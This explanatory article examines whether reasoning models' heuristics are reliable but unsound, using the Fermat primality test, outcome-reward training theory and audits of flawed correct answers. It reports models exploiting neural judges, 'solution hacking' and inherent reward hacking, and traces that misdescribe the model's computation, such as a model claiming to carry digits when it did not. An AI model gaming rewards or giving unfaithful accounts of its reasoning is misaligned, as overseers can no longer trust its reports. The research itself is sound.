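# Should reasoning models rely on heuristics that are reliable but not sound?

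## What separates a reliable method from a sound one

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. Researchers call this text the trace, or the chain of thought, and on a mathematics problem it usually reads like a worked solution. Sometimes it is one, but in other cases the model reaches the correct answer by steps that do not establish it, such as extending a pattern from a few cases, stating a formula from memory or checking a guess only in part. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Guessing does not meet that description, however often the guesses are right.

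A heuristic is a method that usually gives the right answer but doesn't guarantee it. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about when people should rely on heuristics, and developers of reasoning models face a practical version of the same question. Developers can reward a model for correct answers alone, reward it for valid steps as well, or let it search without restrictions and then check what it finds. The choice depends largely on how heuristics fail, and one heuristic from number theory is simple enough to analyze by hand.

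### The base-2 Fermat test

One way to check whether an odd number n is prime, meaning that nothing divides it except 1 and itself, is to try every possible divisor up to the square root of n. This always gives the right answer, but it takes far too long for large numbers. The base-2 Fermat test is much quicker. It divides 2^(n−1) by n and classifies n as prime if the remainder is 1 and as composite otherwise.

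For n = 7, 2^6 = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1, so 7 passes. For n = 9, 2^8 = 256 = 28 × 9 + 4, so 9 fails, as it should.

A result known as Fermat's little theorem guarantees that every odd prime passes. A failure is therefore conclusive, as Pomerance and Wagstaff (2021), in *Some Thoughts on Pseudoprimes*, point out: it proves that the number is not prime. The theorem does not run the other way. The smallest composite number that passes is 341, which is 11 × 31, and the reason takes two lines of arithmetic:

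- 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2^10 leaves remainder 1 on division by 341.
- 2^340 is 34 copies of 2^10 multiplied together. Multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 always gives another such number, because (341a + 1)(341b + 1) = 341(341ab + a + b) + 1. So 2^340 leaves remainder 1 as well.

Composite numbers that pass are base-2 pseudoprimes.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Take the argument "every odd number that passes the test is prime; 341 passes; therefore 341 is prime". It is valid, but its first premise is false, so it is not sound. If we replace 341 with 13, which passes the test (2^12 = 4096 = 315 × 13 + 1) and is prime, the conclusion becomes true, but the argument is still unsound because its first premise is still false. People who mark mathematical work usually don't separate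 validity from the truth of the premises. They call a step invalid if the facts available at that point do not support it, and most research on reasoning models does the same. A solution with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step is called a flawed positive, and the argument about 13 is an example.

A procedure is sound if everything it certifies is true. The Fermat test is sound for certifying that numbers are composite but unsound for certifying that they are prime, because some composite numbers, called pseudoprimes, pass it. Even one pseudoprime would make it unsound, however often the test is right.

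### How often the test is right

A method's reliability, as distinct from its soundness, is the share of correct answers it gives on a stated distribution of problems, which specifies how likely each problem is to appear. For the Fermat test, this share can be calculated exactly over a large range. Science News' *Prime Pursuit* reports 1,091,987,405 primes among the first 25 billion whole numbers. Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff (1980), in *The pseudoprimes to 25·10⁹*, found all 21,853 base-2 pseudoprimes in the same range.

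The test gives a wrong verdict on about one in 572,000 of the 12.5 billion odd numbers in the range, so it is 99.9998 percent reliable on an odd number drawn at random. Among the numbers that pass, about one in 50,000 is composite.

The test is unsound whatever numbers it is given, but its reliability depends on the numbers. It makes no errors on the odd numbers from 3 to 339, and it is wrong on all 21,853 pseudoprimes.

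As the numbers tested get larger, the test's reliability approaches 100 percent, but it never becomes sound. Pomerance and Wagstaff cite an upper limit on how many odd pseudoprimes there can be below a given size, which implies that their share of the numbers that pass shrinks towards zero. They also note that mathematicians have proved there are infinitely many of these pseudoprimes. Conversely, a sound method can be almost useless, like a procedure that certifies 3, 5 and 7 as prime and gives no verdict on any other number.

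### When someone else picks the numbers

An error rate for random numbers applies only if nobody chose the number with the test in mind. Anyone who knows the test can submit 341, a composite that passes, every time. Switching to base 3 shows that 341 is composite, since 3^340 leaves remainder 56 when divided by 341. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes in every base that shares no factor with it. Such composites are called Carmichael numbers, and Pomerance and Wagstaff report that there are infinitely many of them.

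This is a problem in cryptography, where software sometimes receives its primes from another party. The Telegram messenger, for instance, took primes from its server, and a server that supplied a composite instead could have recovered users' secrets. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined how well common cryptographic libraries handled numbers constructed by an attacker. Most of the libraries used the Miller–Rabin test, a stronger relative of the Fermat test that repeats its check with several bases. With a randomly chosen base, a composite passes any one round with probability at most 1/4. For large random composites the probability is almost always much lower, so the OpenSSL library ran fewer rounds on larger numbers and still documented a failure rate below 2^−80. Albrecht and colleagues built 2,048-bit composites that passed with probability 1/16, the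 worst case for two rounds. Another library, GNU GMP, chose its bases using only the number under test, so an attacker could predict them. The team built a 1,024-bit composite that always passed all 15 of the recommended rounds.

OpenSSL's documented figure was a fair estimate for random numbers. It was no guide at all to chosen ones.

Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie–PSW test as a replacement. It combines one Miller–Rabin round with a different type of check. Nobody has found a composite number that passes it, but it remains a heuristic because nobody has proved that none exists.

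For numbers of moderate size, the doubt can be removed completely. *Tables of pseudoprimes and related data*, by Feitsma and Galway, lists all base-2 pseudoprimes below 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. An odd number in that range that fails the Fermat test is composite. One that passes is composite if it is on the list and prime if it is not. If the list is complete, this procedure is sound up to 2^64, even when an attacker chooses the input. The Fermat test alone still classifies nearly all of these numbers correctly, and the list of exceptions takes 2.35 gigabytes to store. Above 2^64 the procedure is no longer guaranteed to be correct, and no finite list could extend the guarantee to every number.

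Nobody has a list like that for the habits of a reasoning model.

### Shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers saw the same pattern well before reasoning models existed, mostly in image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave these cases one name, and much of the current discussion of unsound reasoning derives from their account. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They also acknowledge older names for related effects, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

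Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had relied only on position and learned nothing about shape. The paper also gives a more natural example, a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach.

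A distribution shift is a difference between the problems a model was trained on and those it is given later. Geirhos and colleagues argue that without such a shift, a test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the rule the designers wanted, because both give the same answers. The Fermat test's errors, for example, are very hard to find by random sampling. If an examiner drew 1,000 random odd numbers below 25 billion, the chance of including even one pseudoprime would be about 1 in 570.

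Someone can check the steps of a mathematical solution without waiting for a case where the method fails. By contrast, no proof establishes that a photograph shows a cow, so the only way to catch the shortcut there is to find a photograph on which it fails.

### Correct answers, valid derivations and faithful traces

A solution can have a correct answer, a valid derivation and a trace that describes the model's computation, but any of these can occur without the others. Checking the answer and the steps therefore does not show what the model computed. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) insist on separating the correctness of an answer from the validity of its trace. They also say that their experiments do not measure whether traces match the underlying computation.

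Each property needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can check correctness against an answer key. To check validity, they need a grader (a person or model that judges the written solution) or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A trace is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. To establish faithfulness, researchers must look inside the model or see how its answers change when they alter the prompt or the trace.

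Even a trivial program that answers "prime" when given the number 13 can have one of these properties without another. Its answer is correct in every row below.

| What the program computed | What it wrote | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fermat test | "2^12 leaves remainder 1, so 13 is prime" | No | Yes |
| The Fermat test | "Neither 2 nor 3 divides 13, and 5 × 5 exceeds 13, so 13 is prime" | Yes | No |
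| Trial division | "Neither 2 nor 3 divides 13, and 5 × 5 exceeds 13, so 13 is prime" | Yes | Yes |
| Trial division | "2^12 leaves remainder 1, so 13 is prime" | No | No |

Language models produce such mixtures too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 without comment and gets the right total of 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the derivation is invalid, and the trace can't fully explain how the model got its answer. The paper also cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When researchers asked how it had done the addition, it described carrying digits, which is a valid way to add but not an accurate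 account of what it had done.

Papers do not quite agree on whether a faithful explanation must be sound. Barez and colleagues list soundness among four properties they want from a faithful explanation. They grant that it is not strictly necessary, since a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they treat all four as jointly necessary. The concession seems right, because an accurate record of a bad argument is still accurate. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, separates faithfulness from the correctness of the steps in its instructions to model graders.

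Which property matters depends on what someone wants to know. The trial-division argument proves that 13 is prime no matter what the program did internally, so it is enough for someone who only needs that fact. But predicting the program's answer for 341 requires knowing that the program ran the Fermat test.

### Sound methods that the examiner did not intend

Geirhos and colleagues remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". This is a problem when people count shortcuts, because a method can be unexpected without being unsound.

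Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) study "solution hacking" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A model does this when it reaches a correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the ability the problem targets and gives no valid derivation. Several of their categories are plainly unsound, such as inferring a general rule from a few observed cases. Someone would make this mistake if they checked every odd number from 3 to 339 and concluded that only primes pass the base-2 Fermat test. All 169 cases fit that rule, but the next odd number, 341, is a counterexample.

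Their worked example from mathematics is harder to classify. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, looked for primes among the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied runs of six until one product equaled N. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it replaces the number theory the problem calls for with a local search and shows only that the candidate matches the product.

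But matching the product is enough here. A whole number has only one prime factorization, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes does. As long as the model used a sound primality test and skipped no prime in between, its solution proves the answer. Ren and colleagues accept testing candidates when the check is conclusive, and this case seems to qualify.

The search for six primes may still disappoint an examiner because it shows little about the model's number theory, but that is a complaint about what the problem measures. The search can at worst run out of time, while an unsound method can also give a false answer to the next problem. A tally of "hacked" solutions may count both kinds of method together.

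### How models train, and how developers test them

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. The program usually applies an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward also depends on the quality of the steps.

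*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes the method in detail. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company had the model attempt each question 16 times. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, test cases replaced the known answer. A second reward, equal in weight to the one for correctness, went to attempts that placed the reasoning between the required tags. The score did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

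The training procedure then compares the 16 attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 have the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the correct attempts and lowers that of the text in the wrong ones, within limits on how much the model can change at once. This adjustment applies to the whole attempt, including both sound and unsound steps. If all 16 answers are correct, every attempt has an advantage of zero, so training does not favor proofs over guesses.

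A model that relied on the Fermat test would earn the same reward on 13 as a model that used trial division, and would lose reward only on a pseudoprime. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. If every question had been about a random odd number below 25 billion, the expected number of pseudoprimes in the whole run would have been about 0.6.

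DeepSeek deliberately left the steps unscored because it suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could discover. It also declined to use neural networks to judge answers or steps, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training. Puduppully and colleagues note that another prominent published recipe, for the model Kimi K1.5, also scores traces largely by their final answers.

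Testing usually works the same way. DeepSeek tracked its model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number. The average score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, and reached 86.7 percent when the testers sampled several solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. These scores measure only how often the final number was correct, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess earn the same mark. Someone has to read the solutions to tell them apart, as several teams of auditors have since done.

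## Theory: when rewarding correct answers favours valid reasoning

An outcome reward can improve the steps of a trace only through their effect on the final answer. If valid reasoning leads to correct answers more often than guessing does, then rewarding correct answers should make valid reasoning more common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this argument into a theorem. The proof shows that this result depends heavily on the heuristic being unreliable.

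### The theorem

The theorem concerns one problem that a model attempts many times, as in DeepSeek's training method, which is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Wen and colleagues call a trace correct if it is "logically accurate and complete", which amounts to a valid derivation. Three quantities describe the model's attempts:

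- p is the share of traces that are valid.
- α is the probability that a valid trace ends in a correct answer.
- β is the probability that an invalid trace does.

A complete derivation proves its answer, but α can still be below 1 because the model may miscopy the result or write it in a form that the scoring program rejects. If every invalid trace uses the same heuristic, β is that heuristic's reliability on this problem.

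Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, arguing that pretraining on huge amounts of text gives models strong logical habits. They also assume that the group of attempts is large enough for its average reward to be close to the expected value, and that the attempts do not all earn the same reward.

The average reward is μ = pα + (1−p)β. Valid traces earn α on average, which differs from μ by

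α − pα − (1−p)β = (1−p)(α−β).

Invalid traces earn β on average, which differs from μ by −p(α−β). Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, gives the average advantages:

- valid traces: (1−p)(α−β)/σ
- invalid traces: −p(α−β)/σ

Because every reward is 0 or 1, σ is the square root of μ(1−μ). If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises steadily, even though the training procedure does not check individual steps.

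### A reliable heuristic removes most of the pressure

The table compares a mediocre heuristic with a good one, assuming that 30 percent of the traces are valid and that 95 percent of those end in a correct answer. The figures are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

| | β = 0.60 | β = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward μ | 0.705 | 0.936 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.456 | 0.245 |
| Average advantage of valid traces | +0.54 | +0.06 |
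| Average advantage of invalid traces | −0.23 | −0.02 |

With the better heuristic, the pressure towards validity nearly vanishes. The gap between the two advantages falls from 0.77 to 0.08.

Groups of realistic size weaken the signal further. If 93.6 percent of answers are correct, about 35 percent of groups of 16 contain no wrong answer, so the model learns nothing from them. Small groups also reward lucky guesses. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 whether the model derived the answer or guessed it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies this problem and finds it most directly in tasks with a limited set of possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions.

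Even a small gap might be enough if training ran long enough. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to study scoring programs that sometimes pass wrong solutions and fail right ones. In its model, α − β corresponds to the difference between the pass rates for right and wrong solutions. The sign of this difference determines whether bad solutions die out or take over, and its size mainly affects how fast.

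Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores. The model began at about 12.8 percent accuracy and reached 20.8 percent with perfect scoring. When the difference in pass rates was 0.3, it reached 16.0 or 14.6 percent, depending on which kind of scoring error was common. When the difference was zero, it barely improved, and at −0.1 its accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which GRPO typically includes. According to their equations, such a penalty keeps bad solutions from disappearing completely, and if the difference in pass rates is small, the share of bad solutions stays close to its starting value.

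*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment with real software test suites that let some buggy programs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs fell slightly in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. A buggy program that passes its tests is not quite the same as a flawed positive, but the finding makes it plausible that weakly discouraged errors can persist through a whole training run.

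The table is also based on a heuristic that is right 93 percent of the time on each problem. The base-2 Fermat test instead gives the same result for a number every time, so its β is 1 for 13 and 0 for 341. Consider a heuristic that always succeeds on 93 problems out of 100 and always fails on the other seven, with p and α as before. On the seven, valid traces have an advantage of +1.47 and the heuristic has −0.63. On the other 93, β exceeds α because the heuristic never miscopies an answer, and valid traces have an advantage of −0.29 against +0.12 for the heuristic. Training therefore favours valid traces only on the problems where the heuristic fails. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β and that training can then reinforce invalid traces.

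### Strategies instead of finished traces

The proof applies to any property that makes a reasoning trace more likely to reach the right answer, not just validity. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short", and conclude that training favors long traces if those more often reach the right answer. They offer this as an explanation of why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training.

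Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the general rule. Suppose that n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and that some feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the feature up or down according to the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n).

The feature can be anything a trace either has or lacks, including a choice of strategy. If a model uses a heuristic in ten of 16 attempts and gets nine right, and tries a full derivation in the other six and gets three right, the heuristic appears in 9 of the 12 successes and 1 of the 4 failures. The rule therefore gives 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 for the heuristic and −0.5 for the derivation. Abdulsalam and colleagues present the rule as a guide to direction, not a full model of training, because it leaves out several details of the algorithm.

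This matters because a model can't simply opt for a valid derivation. It can only attempt one, and it may slip on the way. The following figures are invented to show the effect:

| Kind of trace | Share of attempts | Correct answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation without a slip | 30% | 95% | +0.23 |
| Derivation with a slip | 10% | 30% | −1.72 |
| Heuristic | 60% | 93% | +0.17 |

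The theorem's inequalities hold here. Valid traces are right 95 percent of the time and invalid ones, taken together, 84 percent, so valid traces have a positive average advantage and invalid ones a negative one. But attempted derivations, including those with slips, are right only 79 percent of the time and have an average advantage of −0.26. If the rate of slips stays fixed, training will shift the model from derivations to the heuristic, so the share of valid traces will fall.

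The two comparisons do not contradict each other, because they classify derivations that contain a slip differently. The theorem groups them with the heuristic as invalid, which lowers β, while a comparison of strategies counts them as failed attempts to derive the answer. The theorem's weak point is its last step, which infers from a positive average advantage that the share of valid traces will grow. This holds only if training makes valid traces more likely without also affecting the failed attempts that start the same way.

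Training can also teach a model to slip less often, and the large difference between +0.23 and −1.72 is a strong signal to do so. In this example, derivations would outperform the heuristic once slips affected fewer than about 3 percent of them. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly the model improves or how quickly it abandons derivations, so it can't determine whether the model would reach that level of skill before it had largely stopped attempting them.

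Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap and speed up progress. The example suggests that β can rise instead. As derivations with slips disappear, the remaining invalid traces are the ones that usually reach the correct answer, so β rises from 0.84 towards 0.93.

If two methods always give the right answer, they earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the method that was more common at the start then gradually replaces the other. They treat this as a loss of diversity among good solutions. But if "good" means only that the answer is correct, a heuristic that never fails on the training problems could replace a sound derivation in the same way.

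Rewarding correct answers favours valid reasoning when invalid steps often lead to wrong answers. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on a symbol-rewriting task in which a program could classify every step. GRPO with a reward for correct final answers kept invalid shortcuts rare. A simpler method that copied successful attempts and discarded failures produced many more of them, because it couldn't compare successes with failures.

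### A proof about a whole training run

Wen and colleagues' theorem describes the direction of an update but does not model the network being updated. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) follows training from beginning to end, which required a much simpler task and model.

Their task uses two separate chains of n points, with an arrow from each point to the next. The model receives all the arrows in arbitrary order, plus a starting point, and must name the last point in the starting point's chain. It may write other points first, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the right endpoint before the wrong one. The team proved, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the task for all chain lengths if it has to answer immediately.

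With intermediate steps, even a one-layer transformer can do it by following the arrows. It can also earn almost full reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain for an arbitrarily long time before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training nevertheless leads to the direct solution if the training set contains enough simple examples, which start within a fixed distance of the end. Training time grows polynomially with chain length, and the trained model reliably follows the arrows from any starting point, including those farther from the end than any in training.

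If every example instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This is because a jump to a distant point makes the two endpoints equally likely. Suppose, to simplify, that a model follows the arrow with probability 0.9 and otherwise jumps. Three steps from the end, it avoids jumping 73 percent of the time and answers correctly about 86 percent of the time. Fifty steps away, it almost always jumps at least once, and its accuracy is 50.3 percent. Following arrows slightly more often would hardly change that figure, so the reward provides almost no training signal.

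The proof covers a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. It assumes that

- the model already prefers following arrows to reversing them, and sometimes switches chains;
- it writes only points and never repeats the previous one;
- training changes only one of its two weight matrices, which starts out treating all points alike;
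- training follows exact average gradients in continuous time, not noisy estimates from samples.

Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the main effects persisted in experiments that relaxed most of these conditions. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the final answer and the required format. On new problems at the highest of 15 levels of complexity, the model reached 52.9 percent accuracy when trained only on that level, 96.2 percent when trained on a mixture of all 15, and 91.6 percent when trained on a mixture of the ten easiest. For a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, a language model annotated 100 correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the chain back and then computed forward along it.

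This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce systematic reasoning, but the competing methods were weak. Wandering along the correct chain is slow but sound, because every link stays within that chain. Jumping is unsound, but it leads to the right answer only half the time, and the proof does not include a shortcut that works 93 percent of the time.

Simple problems let a weak model succeed by valid steps often enough to learn from them, but in many subjects heuristics also work best on simple problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training on very simple problems alone did not prepare a model for complex ones.

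### When valid traces are rare

*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which many invalid traces earn full reward. One example is a parity problem. The input is a string of d random bits, and a hidden rule selects k of them. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In each trace, the model picks bits one at a time and updates a running result.

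Suppose the rule selects bits 1, 2 and 3, but the trace uses bits 1, 2 and 5. The trace still gives the right answer whenever bits 3 and 5 are equal, which happens for half of all inputs. Bu and colleagues call this "inherent reward hacking", because checking the final bit cannot detect the wrong choice.

In Wen and colleagues' theorem, α is 1 and β is about one half, so the gap between them is wide, but p is tiny. There are 56 ways to choose three bits out of eight, and the number grows rapidly for longer strings and larger k. Training would strongly reinforce a valid trace if the model produced one, but it almost never does, and about half of the invalid traces earn the same reward.

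Bu and colleagues proved that direct training with their method needs at least on the order of d^(2k+2) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A curriculum, which moves from easier tasks to harder ones, reduces this to at most about (k+1)d². One version rewards correct results after one step, then after two, and so on. Another gives the model most of a correct trace and gradually provides less of it. In an experiment with eight bits, three of them selected, both curricula converged with 76 samples, while direct training took 1,600,076. The directly trained model still gave substantial weight to wrong connections between steps.

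The lower bound applies to the simple gradient method analyzed, and other algorithms can solve parity problems much faster. The curricula also use extra information. Rewarding the result after each additional step uses only right-or-wrong scores, but someone must know the correct intermediate results, which makes this close to a process reward.

### Training a grader on outcomes alone

Outcome rewards can also train a grader, often called a verifier. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had models read a solution, write out their thinking, mark each step as valid or invalid and then judge the solution as a whole. They based the reward only on the overall judgment and asked when this forces the written thinking to contain information about the steps.

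Their answer uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let D be whether the solution is really correct, Y the true validity of its steps, R what the grader has represented internally before it starts writing, and Z the text it writes. If the grader's overall judgment is wrong with probability P_e, then

information in Z about Y ≥ H(D given R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D given Y and R),

where H_b(P_e) is the entropy of an event with probability P_e. The information on the left is what Z adds to R.

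The proof starts from the grader's uncertainty about the outcome, H(D given R). Fano's inequality implies that at most H_b(P_e) of this uncertainty remains after the text is written, so the text must contain at least the difference in information. Some of that information might be about the outcome but not the steps. This part cannot exceed the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the validity of every step were known, and subtracting that maximum gives the bound.

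The guarantee weakens if the grader can predict the outcome before it starts writing, if training fails to make its judgments accurate, or if the validity of the steps does not determine whether the solution is correct. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may not be able to express the information as faithful step-by-step reasoning.

Flawed positives are the case in which invalid steps do not determine the outcome. The earlier figures show how much this can weaken the guarantee. Suppose again that 30 percent of solutions are valid and 95 percent of those are correct, that the grader knows nothing in advance, and that Y records only whether the whole solution is valid. If invalid solutions are correct 60 percent of the time, a grader that never errs is guaranteed to write at least about 0.11 bits of information about validity. If they are correct 93 percent of the time, that minimum falls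 to about 0.001 bits. Both figures are calculated from the bound, and an actual grader may write more.

Fan and colleagues' graders often did learn to check steps. After training on 3,200 solutions labeled only as correct or incorrect, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A related model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving its labels, but only 0.7 when it gave the labels alone. The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where a failure may come from a missing action rather than an invalid step. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall judgments improved quickly, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that this model found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong.

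### From the proofs to large models

None of these proofs shows that a large reasoning model reasons validly. Wen and colleagues state that their theorem covers the training problems and does not guarantee generalization to others. Ran-Milo and colleagues list the one-layer linear model and the synthetic task among their limitations. Experiments on larger models can show that a mechanism still operates outside the simplified setting, as theirs did on equations, but they cannot show that it dominates when a model can draw on thousands of heuristics from pretraining.

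The proofs help identify what to measure. They show that rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning steps under stated conditions, but not that enough of this training will always make the reasoning valid. The result depends on how often heuristics fail on the training problems, how often attempted derivations contain errors, and how common valid traces are at the start. Researchers cannot derive these quantities for a large model from first principles, so they have to estimate them from its solutions. A natural first measurement is the share of correct answers that rest on invalid steps.

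## Audits of correct answers given by leading models

The most direct way to measure that share is to have experts read the solutions. In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 traces by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. The problems came from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose designers tried to make the answers difficult to guess. Thirteen traces ended in a correct answer. The model solved the problem as intended in more than half of those, but in a substantial minority it was "cheesing", Epoch AI's term for essentially guessing an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. In one case the model formed a correct conjecture informally and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it.

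Thirteen solutions are too few to give a useful rate, and OpenAI both ran the test and supplied the traces. But the unproved conjecture illustrates a problem that arises in every later audit. The conjecture was true, so the trace had a gap rather than a false statement, and auditors disagree on whether a gap counts as a flaw. This is partly why their estimates of the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning range from about 1 percent to 44 percent.

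### How an invalid step can lead to the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, identified six types of flaw in solutions that reached correct answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward, collected four solutions to each of 170 mathematics problems, and had four annotators look for flaws in the solutions with correct answers.

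| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then stating the rule for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
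| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |

Some of these are much worse than others. One extra line would repair the division by x, but cancelling digits can't be repaired, because it turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16.

In one of their worked examples, a coincidence hides an error. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model confused operations with rounds, so it undid six operations, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two rounds return a point to where it was. If the point had reached (−7, −1) after five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer,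 (7, 3).

The annotators judged 152 of this model's 403 correct solutions, or 38 percent, to be flawed. Flaws were much more common on harder problems. Across this model and a second version trained on problem-specific marking schemes, 14 percent of correct solutions were flawed on MATH500, the easiest of the four problem sets, and 53 percent on OlympiadBench.

Larger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the team chose problems that invite flawed solutions. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that annotators sometimes couldn't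 tell whether it had skipped a step or just not written it down.

One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one pair by trial, tried a few others that didn't work, and declared the first one unique. It was right but gave no proof, although a short one exists. For positive numbers, 1 + 2a is at least 2√(2a), 2 + 2b is at least 4√b, and 2a + b is at least 2√(2ab). Their product is therefore at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1.

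### Answers without reasoning

A miracle step needs a different explanation, because the answer must have come from something other than the written steps. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that derives x = −827 from a wrong equation and then continues with the correct value, x = 73.

They tested whether the model could reach such answers without reasoning by making it write only a final answer and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83 percent of problems where the model had produced a miracle step and 63 percent of problems with other types of flaw. The team suspects that the model had seen some of the questions and answers in pretraining.

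The difference fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, as they acknowledge. Sixty-four candidates give a model many chances to include the right answer, and it may also be able to estimate the answer. For one problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like a close estimate than a memory. Either way, the model could reach the answer without the derivation it wrote.

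### Guesses written up as proofs

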